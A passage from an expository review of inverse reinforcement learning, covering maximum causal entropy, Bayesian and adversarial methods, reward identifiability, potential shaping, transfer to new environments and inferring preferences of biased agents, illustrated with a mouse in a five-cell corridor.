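If the expert passes more cheese than the model predicts, the weight on cheese goes up. Learning stops when the two totals match, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng started from.

Suppose the observer records ten runs from cell 2. Eight go straight to the cheese and two go straight to cell 0. To keep the sum short, let these two direct walks be the only possible paths, and let the single feature be 1 for the path to the cheese and 0 for the other. At θ = 0 the model assigns the cheese path a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and θ rises. It stops at log 4, about 1.39, where that probability reaches 0.8. Under the optimal model, the same ten runs would imply that the mouse values both ends equally, since an optimal agent takes both paths only when it is indifferent between them. If all ten runs had ended at the cheese, the gradient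 would never reach 0 and θ would grow without limit, so practical methods also penalize large weights.

A large environment has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action, much as soft value iteration does, and then forwards from the start to calculate how often the agent is expected to pass through each state. This was fast enough for a map of the Pittsburgh area with more than 300,000 road segments. The data came from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, and the features included road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn.

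On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. A model based on Boltzmann-rational choices at each junction reached 77.3%, and one that always predicted the fastest route reached 72.4%. Learning a reward from the drivers therefore improved route prediction a good deal, but the choice between the two noisy models made only a small difference.

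The two models disagree about routes that branch. If there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their opening stretch, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because equally good routes should be equally likely. Whether it is a flaw depends on how the driver chooses, since someone who decides only at each junction might well behave as the Boltzmann model predicts.

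The path model has its own flaw when the outcomes of actions are random. Suppose one action always has the same outcome and another leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Maximizing the entropy of paths makes all three possible paths equally likely, so the agent chooses the second action two times out of three only because its outcome is uncertain. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them. With no other constraint, each action then has a probability of one half.

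Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reward from the problem of maximizing causal entropy while matching the expert's features. The standard way to solve such a constrained problem is to assign a Lagrange multiplier to the mismatch in each feature, and these multipliers are the reward weights. The algorithm alternates between computing the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights by the difference between observed and expected features. Gleave and Toyer also derive the same weights by finding the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable under the MCE model. This second derivation doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features, so a neural network can represent it instead.

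### Bayesian inference in the corridor

These algorithms return one reward even when the data support several almost equally well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give a probability to each candidate reward. By Bayes's rule,

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R)

Under the Boltzmann model, the likelihood P(data | R) is the product of the probabilities of the actions observed at each step. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses the same formula.

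Suppose the observer knows that the corridor contains cheese at cell 4 or at cell 0 and considers the two equally likely. The mouse knows where the cheese is, starts in cell 2 and has β = 5. It steps right. If the cheese is at cell 4, the probability of that step is 0.70. If the cheese is at cell 0, the corridor is a mirror image, so stepping right is the mistake, with a probability of 0.30. The probability that the cheese is at cell 4 rises from 0.50 to

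0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70

The mouse is now in cell 3 and steps right again. With the cheese at cell 4, this has a probability of 0.72. With the cheese at cell 0, the mouse would be throwing away a run worth 0.81 by walking out of the wrong end, and the probability of that is only 0.017. The new probability is

(0.70 × 0.72) / (0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.017) ≈ 0.99

The second step multiplies the odds by about 42, compared with 2.4 for the first. A mouse that wants the cheese at cell 4 is about as likely to take the second step (72%) as the first (70%). The difference arises almost entirely because a mouse that wants the cheese at cell 0 is much less likely to take the second step. It would lose only 0.171 of its return by starting in the wrong direction, but it could not undo a step into cell 4. An action is strong evidence for a goal when it would greatly reduce the return of an agent with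 any other goal.

If the mouse had instead turned back at cell 3, the probability of cheese at cell 4 would have fallen to 0.40. Turning back lowers the odds by a factor of only about 3.5, because a mouse that wants the cheese at cell 4 would still turn back 28% of the time.

The answer also depends on how rational the observer assumes the mouse is. At β = 1, two steps right raise the probability only to 0.68, while under the optimal model the first step raises it to 1. The MCE model with α = 0.2 gives 0.65 after one step and 0.99 after two. In every case, the observer compares only the two hypotheses it started with. Neither includes a mouse that goes right out of habit, so the observer could not discover such a habit from any amount of data.

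Bayesian IRL shows how uncertain the inferred reward is, but it requires solving the decision problem again for each candidate reward to get its action values. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. Bayesian IRL also reveals assumptions in other methods. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule picks the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be near 0. The penalty λ therefore amounts to an assumption about what agents usually want.

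### Neural networks and readable code

In large problems the sum Z(θ) is very hard to estimate. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), avoids computing it by training two networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates the expert. The other, the discriminator, judges whether a step came from the expert or the imitator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) gives its formula:

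D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) )

The imitator learns to produce steps that resemble the expert's, and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Once the imitation is perfect, the optimal discriminator assigns every step a probability of one half of coming from the expert. This requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s), where f is the discriminator's learned function and π is the imitator's policy. The function is f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s). The method keeps g as the inferred reward, while h absorbs differences in value between states that only help the agent along the way. The objective matches that of maximum causal entropy IRL, so the method assumes the same model of behaviour.

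A reward stored in a neural network is hard to inspect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a short Python program. The language model drafts several programs from recordings of an expert, each meant to score the expert's states above those of a random policy. Over many rounds, the method keeps the best programs and uses the language model to correct them, based on the states they score wrongly. It can also train a policy on the best program and add that policy's runs to the bad examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward. On a set of simulated maze tasks, a policy trained from eight expert runs per task succeeded 92% of the time. An adversarial imitation method with 2,000 runs per task reached 31%, and training on the true reward reached 95%.

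The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. In the mazes, an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert run as a good example. Both methods received this help, but a language model can more easily guess the task from such a state. On a simulated humanoid body, whose state is long lists of numbers, the programs did worse than adversarial methods with 200 expert runs. Still, a person can read a program and see whether it rewards reaching the coin or reaching the wall, which is difficult with a network.

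### How people infer goals

Bayesian inference about goals also describes fairly well how people infer the goals of others they watch. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people short animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three marked places it might be heading for. Some mazes had an obstacle with a gap in it, so the same movement could be a direct route to a place in one maze and a detour in another. The participants rated how likely each place was to be the figure's goal.

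Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. Three assumed that the figure planned its route with some noise, and used Bayes's rule to infer its goal from its movements. They differed in the goals they allowed: a single fixed goal, a goal that could change on the way, or a goal with an intermediate stop. The fourth model used only the figure's latest movement. When people judged the goal as the animation unfolded, the predictions of the changing-goal model correlated with their average ratings at above 0.9 and were better than those of the fixed-goal model, which could not explain a figure that changed course.

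But the model that used only the latest movement did nearly as well, so this result was weak evidence that people reason about plans. In a further experiment, participants judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment, after they had seen what came next. The simple model did clearly worse here. In another experiment, participants watched the same figure make several journeys, and the model with intermediate stops fitted best. People seem to adjust the set of candidate goals to what they have seen, which the observer in the corridor could not do. The experiments show how people infer goals in simple mazes, where the researchers decided what the figure was doing. Agreement between the model and the participants does not show that either would be right about a real agent.

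### When a reward is worth more than a policy

An observer who only wants to reproduce an agent's behaviour can skip the reward and train a policy directly on the recorded states and actions, a form of supervised learning called behavioural cloning. The standard reason for inferring the reward instead, given by Abbeel and Ng, is that reinforcement learning assumes the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The reward for the corridor needs only one number, whereas a policy has to specify an action for every state.

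The difference matters most in states that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the observer has only the two steps from cells 2 and 3. A cloned policy has no data for cell 1 and may do anything there. An observer who has inferred that the mouse wants the cheese at cell 4 can work out that it should go right. In a gridworld of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer recorded runs than a program that copied the expert's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere. Small errors also build up in a cloned policy, because each one can lead to a state the expert never visited, where further errors are more likely. One remedy, mentioned in the notes *Inverse RL*, is to keep asking the expert what to do in the states the imitator reaches.

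Cloning is enough when the recordings cover nearly every situation the imitator will face and the environment won't change. It can also be the better choice for an agent that acts from habit, such as the model-free mouse that kept walking to the empty end of the corridor, because a policy summarises such an agent more accurately than a reward does.

Skalse and Abate add that an observer who only wants to imitate an agent does not need its real reward, but one who wants to understand its motives does. They also prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the rewards that fit a policy are interchangeable in the environment where the observer recorded it, but may not be elsewhere. One example is the reward of 0.8 at cell 0 and 1 at cell 4, which passed Ng and Russell's test. In the original corridor, a mouse maximising this reward goes right from every cell, just as it would if only the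 cheese were rewarded. If the corridor becomes one cell longer and the cheese moves to the new end, walking to the cheese from cell 1 is worth only 0.729, less than the 0.8 at cell 0. The mouse then goes left from cell 1 under this reward, but would still go right if only the cheese were rewarded.

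## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows the mouse's entire policy and uses the right behavioural model can only narrow the reward down to a set of possible functions, a limit that researchers call partial identifiability. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the mouse does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so an optimal mouse acts the same whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100.

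A constant reward other than 0 fits every policy only if the agent keeps collecting it forever. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for every step would make the mouse pace between the middle cells, because reaching either end stops the reward. Rescaling the reward changes the behaviour of a noisy agent. A Boltzmann-rational mouse with β = 5 steps right from cell 3 with a probability of 72% if the cheese is worth 1, and 87% if it is worth 2. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale of the reward, but one who doesn't can't tell whether the reward is larger or the mouse is more reliable.

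### Potential shaping

Other changes can make a reward look completely different without affecting behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for states where the episode ends. Then define a new reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The proof takes only a few lines. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

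(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so do the later terms. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because the potential is 0 at the end of an episode, and in a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term towards 0. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

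In the corridor, let the potential be 2 at cell 3 and 0 everywhere else. Three steps then have a new reward, and all the others still give 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| From cell 3 to the cheese | 1 | −1 |
| From cell 3 back to cell 2 | 0 | −2 |

In cell 3, going right now earns −1. Going left earns −2 and leads to cell 2, which is still worth 0.9, for a total of −2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.19. Going right is still better by the same 0.19 as before. The mouse also gains nothing by entering cell 3 repeatedly. Each entry earns an extra 1.8, but going back one step later earns −2, which is discounted to −1.8 and cancels the gain.

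The mouse behaves as before, but its reward now looks like that of an animal that enjoys cell 3 and dislikes cheese. Anyone who treats positive inferred rewards as likes and negative ones as dislikes can therefore get them backwards. More data does not help, because both rewards give every action the same probability. A Bayesian observer who starts out thinking the two rewards equally likely will still think so after a million steps.

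### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy under each of the three standard behavioural models. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or both. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

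For example, suppose the floor of cell 3 is slippery, so a step right reaches the cheese 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the mouse where it was. A reward of 1 for the cheese and 0 for slipping gives the step an expected reward of 0.8. So does a reward of 0 for the cheese and 4 for slipping. The mouse acts identically under both, although the first describes a mouse that wants cheese and the second a mouse that likes slipping. Outcomes that never happen don't affect the expected reward, so any reward for them fits the same behaviour.

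Under the optimal model, many more rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can give each state any value, then choose rewards under which the optimal actions achieve those values and every other action falls short by whatever amount the observer chooses. That is why the reward of 0.8 at cell 0 and 1 at cell 4 fits an optimal mouse as well as the original reward does.

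An observer could tell the two rewards apart if the mouse sometimes made mistakes. With the bigger reward at cell 0, going left from cell 1 is worth 0.8 and going right is worth 0.81, so a Boltzmann-rational mouse with β = 5 goes right only 51% of the time, compared with 98% under the original reward. A mouse that never makes mistakes goes right every time under both rewards, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. If two actions are equally good and an agent always takes the same one, the observer also can't recover the full set of optimal policies.

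### When the ambiguity is harmless

An engineer who wants a robot to do what the mouse does, in the same corridor, can use any reward that fits the mouse's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the environment and discount factor stay the same, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy rank all policies in the same order. A robot trained on the shaped reward would learn to walk to the cheese, and even if its training stopped early, both rewards would rank its policy the same way against any other.

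Under the optimal model, the rewards that fit have the same best policies but don't all rank the other policies the same way. If cell 0 is worth 0.8, "always left" earns 0.72 from cell 2, far more than pacing forever. Under the original reward, both earn nothing. If training doesn't find the best policy, the choice among mediocre ones therefore depends on which reward the engineer picked.

Comparing rewards number by number is misleading, because rewards that look different can be equivalent. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances that first removes the differences that don't matter. One way is to choose any policy and replace each action's reward with the gain or loss from taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. With "always right" as the policy, the original and the shaped rewards both become 0 for every step right,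 and −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19 for the steps left from cells 1, 2 and 3. Dividing these numbers by their overall size removes the units. The distance between the two resulting rewards is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite order.

### A wall in the corridor

The ambiguity starts to matter when someone uses the inferred reward in a different environment. Many methods record a reward by state and action, without the state that follows. In the shaped corridor, the entry for stepping right from cell 2 is then 1.8. Now put a wall between cells 2 and 3. A mouse that steps right from cell 2 bumps into the wall and stays where it is, so under the inferred reward it can collect 1.8 at every step. Pushing the wall forever is worth

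1.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.9² × 1.8 + … = 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18

It is worth 0 under the true reward. A robot trained on the inferred reward would spend its time pushing a wall, even though the mouse it was modelled on does not value doing so.

The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment applies the shaping formula to the state the agent actually reaches, so this example does not contradict it. When a push leaves the mouse in cell 2, both potentials are 0, so the formula adds no reward. The figure of 1.8 assumes that stepping right still leads to cell 3. An observer who recorded rewards by next state as well would avoid this error, but would have no evidence about the reward for pushing a wall, because nothing in the open corridor stops the mouse from moving. By S′-redistribution, any reward for that event fits the behaviour equally well.

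Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If cell 3 has a potential of 20 instead of 2, entering it gives a reward of 18 and reaching the cheese gives −19. A mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 still goes right from cell 2, for a return of 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.9. If the discount factor rises to 0.95, the same walk has a return of 18 − 0.95 × 19 = −0.05, and the mouse does better to walk away from the cheese and leave at cell 0. With the true reward, the mouse would still go for the cheese at the higher discount factor. The larger the potential, the smaller the change in the discount factor needed to reverse the behaviour.

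That is why Skalse and Abate's results about transfer to new environments are so pessimistic. They show that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The two rewards in such a pair lead to nearly opposite behaviour. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. These results describe the worst case among the rewards that fit. A method biased towards small rewards probably wouldn't return a potential of 20, but its success in a new environment would then depend on that bias rather than on anything the observer saw.

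### Changing the maze on purpose

One remedy is to watch the mouse in the walled corridor too. If it doesn't stand pushing against the wall, the observer can discard the reward of 1.8. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) turn this idea into a method in which the observer chooses a series of environments and sees how an optimal agent behaves in each. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

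"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why a reward remains unknown. Representational unidentifiability covers the choice of units and the addition of a constant to every reward. Rewards that differ only in these ways lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so the ambiguity is harmless and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environments tried so far do not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, which it passes on the way. With new walls, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which shows that it values both and puts limits on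 how much.

If the observer can choose any transition probabilities at all, a few experiments are enough to find the reward of every state:

1. Group the states into pairs and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one of the pair. Its choice reveals which pays more. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state for good. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent is indifferent.

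The second step uses the gamble with which von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility, but sets it in a maze. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because a single environment can test all the pairs or all the gambles at once. About twenty experiments are enough for a hundred states and a precision of 0.01.

Few observers have such freedom. An experimenter can build walls in a maze but can't make a step in one corner carry the mouse to the opposite one. For these cases, Amin and Singh choose each new environment so that even the least informative response would rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When the observer saw only one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings left the estimated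 reward for at least one square off by more than 5.

No such experiment can rule out the zero reward. An agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, including what an agent with a definite goal would do, so Amin and Singh do not require their method to identify the zero reward. This problem arises from assuming that the agent is optimal, since a Boltzmann-rational agent with no preferences would choose at random, which an observer would soon notice.

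### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model, and give a formula for every reward that fits its policy:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v(s) is the agent's value for each state, including the entropy bonus. The observer can set it to any number because the policy doesn't contain enough information to fix every reward. The corridor has three cells with two actions each, so there are six unknown rewards. The policy gives only three independent numbers, since the probability of going right in a cell also fixes the probability of going left. That leaves three numbers free, one v(s) for each cell.

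Setting every v(s) to 0 gives an odd but valid account of the mouse. With α = 0.2, the rewards for going left and right are −1.00 and about 0 in cell 1, −0.21 and −0.09 in cell 2, and −0.14 for both in cell 3. This mouse has no interest in cheese and no need to look ahead. It finds some steps more unpleasant than others in each cell, yet it behaves exactly like the mouse that plans its way to the cheese. An observer who sees behaviour in only one environment therefore can't tell whether an agent acts to bring about later results or only prefers certain movements. The behaviour reflects both immediate reward and the value of what comes next, and the observer needs other evidence to separate them.

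Cao and colleagues do this with a second agent that has the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. Each agent has its own values v, and the formula must give the same reward for both. This yields one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknown values for every state. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which no further data about choices could fix.

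*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) provides a test of whether situations are different enough, which a computer can run before anyone observes an agent. The test checks the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. It is especially simple when two agents share an environment with two actions but have different discount factors. In that case, the difference between the two actions' transition matrices must have a rank one less than the number of states.

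The corridor fails this test. It has five cells, so the rank would have to be 4, but neither action leads anywhere in the two end cells, so only three rows are nonzero. Suppose one mouse has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5. Both receive an extra reward of 1.45 for each step into cell 2, −1.4 for each step out of it, and 1 for leaving the corridor at either end. Neither mouse changes its behaviour, because the extra rewards favour no action over another. From cell 1, for instance, both mice gain an extra 1 in total whatever they do.

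Adding walls narrows down the possible rewards better here. Suppose the observer watches a mouse in the open corridor and again with walls on both sides of cell 2, and knows that no reward follows the end of a run. The equations then determine the whole reward, including the value of the cheese, except for a constant amount that the mouse receives at every step whatever it does. When the mouse leaves, it receives all the remaining amounts as one sum.

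### What more environments cannot reveal

Some rewards cannot be identified however many agents and environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes by its own rules whatever the agent does, like the weather. If a lamp above the corridor turns on and off by itself, nothing the mouse does can show whether it likes or dislikes the light. This ambiguity matters only once the mouse can control the lamp, for example with a switch.

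An observer can reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer possible rewards. If the observer assumes that only arriving at the two ends can be rewarding, a single corridor is enough to identify the rewards of a Boltzmann-rational mouse with a known β of 5. Its 72% in cell 3 implies that the cheese is worth 1, and its 98% in cell 1 then implies that cell 0 is worth 0. Rolland and colleagues give a general test for rewards built from a list of features. The result is also easier to interpret, but it can be wrong if the list omits something the mouse finds rewarding. If the mouse enjoyed the feel of cell 3, this observer would attribute the effect to the cheese.

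Measurement error is another problem, because in practice observers estimate policies and transition probabilities from limited data. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments barely differ, small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward. The rank test can also mislead, since tiny errors in the transition probabilities are enough to make two rows look independent when they aren't.

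Every extra environment also takes time, especially if a skilled person has to demonstrate the task in each one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the most informative environments. The method first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It then repeatedly chooses the environment in which the expert's behaviour would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In the open corridor, the potential of cell 3 has no effect on behaviour, so more runs there would not help to estimate it, but runs with a wall beside cell 3 would.

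In Villin and colleagues' experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. They also prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of observation, however many environments there are. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. If the observer has the noise level wrong, an additional error remains. In an environment unlike the available ones, some error may persist no matter how long the observer watches, because behaviour there can depend on parts of the reward that did not influence behaviour in the old environments.

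## Inferring the goals of agents that make mistakes

The standard behavioural models assume that an agent either makes no mistakes or makes them at random. Random mistakes average out, so if a mouse goes the wrong way 30% of the time, an observer with a long enough record can still tell which end of the corridor it prefers. But people often repeat the same mistake, and an observer using these models then becomes more confident in the wrong goal as the record gets longer.

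### Giving in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that people's mistakes are random will conclude that this person prefers smoking. That conclusion may predict the person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

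Evans and colleagues' main example is a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. They explain this by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café meal is worth 8. When the doughnuts are four steps away and the café is six, their discounted values are 5/5 = 1 and 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so the walker heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 5 and 8/3 ≈ 2.67, so the walker goes in. Ordinary discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ for each step, can't produce this change of mind, because the café is two steps further than the doughnuts at both moments and the comparison is always between 5 and 8γ².

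A sophisticated walker, unlike a naive one, foresees the change of mind and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes that errors are random has to treat this detour as a mistake, although it is the best evidence of what the walker wants.

Evans and colleagues compared two models on three trips, in which someone ate doughnuts twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to noise. The other model inferred preferences, noise and type of discounting together, and assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so this may not be a real majority, but clearly many of them did not judge the preference only by how often the person ate at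 each place.

Participants' explanations also depended on what they knew about the walker. Those who had seen earlier trips to the café, and knew that the walker was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation of the stop for doughnuts. Those without this background favoured other explanations that also fit the walk, for example that the walker didn't know about a closer doughnut shop or liked the second one better.

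### Planners and rewards

If the observer has to infer an agent's biases as well as its reward, behaviour alone does little to determine either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is its reward function, and p is its planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy.

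Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. The proof is a planner that outputs the policy π whatever reward function it is given. A mouse that always walks right could therefore love cheese, hate cheese or care only about turning left, if its planner is odd enough. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward function.

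This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which an observer can reduce by adding walls to the corridor. Adding walls may not help here, because a planner can respond to them in any way that matches what the observer sees.

Suppose a robot must act on the mouse's behalf without knowing the mouse's reward. The robot's regret under a given reward is the best possible return minus the return its policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy the robot might follow, some reward gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. This is because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so the larger of the two is at least half the gap.

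Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 of the corridor, and one end is worth 1 and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it walks right, it earns 0.9 or −0.9, for a regret of 0 or 1.8. If it paces forever without reaching either end, it earns nothing and its regret is 0.9 in both cases, which is half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower regret. But this bound is for the worst case, and a robot with good reason to think that mice like cheese can expect to do much better.

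### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. One might hope that the same rule, Occam's razor, would exclude the absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three degenerate pairs, each of which fits any policy π:

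- An indifferent planner, which outputs π for every reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere. This mouse wants nothing and walks right anyway.
- A greedy planner, which looks only at the next reward, with a reward of 1 for every action that π takes and 0 for every other action. This mouse gets a point for each step right.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest next reward, with −1 for every action that π takes and 0 for every other. This mouse loses a point for each step right and always does what it likes least.

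All three walk to the cheese, but their rewards would mislead anyone who wanted to help. A robot that adopted the greedy mouse's reward and planned ahead would never reach the cheese. It would pace between cells 2 and 3, collecting a point on every other step. From cell 2, pacing is worth about 5.3, compared with 1.9 for walking straight out.

Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program that describes a compatible pair into a program for the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. A program for π needs only a few extra lines to produce each of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex than π. All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short addition, so the agent's true pair has a counterpart of similar complexity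 with the opposite reward. For example, an ordinary mouse's behavior also fits a mouse that hates cheese and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the additions are short. The condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the result is semi-formal when applied to people.

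They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this. First, a correct planner for a human would need a lot of detail about biases. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they offer for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational and may change their minds when the question is reworded, so any judgement of rationality contains information about the person judging that is not in the policy. Third, thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

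The conjecture is needed because pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. In a large maze, the shortest program for a rational mouse's policy may well consist of a planning method and the location of the cheese. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that whole program plus a few more lines, so the prior would assign it a lower probability than the true pair. Humans are a harder case because, if a correct account of their biases takes thousands of bits beyond what the policy contains, the prior makes the degenerate pairs far more probable.

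Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows planners that are indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

### Evidence beyond the policy

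Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like or which rewards are plausible, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply these assumptions. One example is the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

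People make such assumptions, since they judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Those who blamed the doughnuts on temptation relied on ideas about human weakness that they could not have got from the path on the screen. A programmer could try to write these shared assumptions down, but they are not universal. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the programmer would still have to choose whose judgements to use.

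Narrow problems need weaker assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to learn from single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty how someone weighs one kind of error against the other, such as treating a healthy patient against missing an illness. It shows that an observer can identify this trade-off exactly in some cases, even if the person decides suboptimally, and that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. Many of the biases that affect long plans do not arise in single decisions.

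Another way to infer an agent's goals is to examine how it reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a hand that beats everything except four tens, against an opponent who has been betting very confidently. If she wants money, she has probably estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half. If she wants to charm her opponent by letting him win, she has estimated it from his manner and called because it was below a half. The two rewards are exact opposites and the call is rational under both, but the calculation behind it would show which one she has. The observer would need to know what each part of the calculation represents, however, and couldn't rely on labels, which can be wrong in a program and don't exist in a brain. Watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards would also help, but only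 with some assumptions about how she plans.

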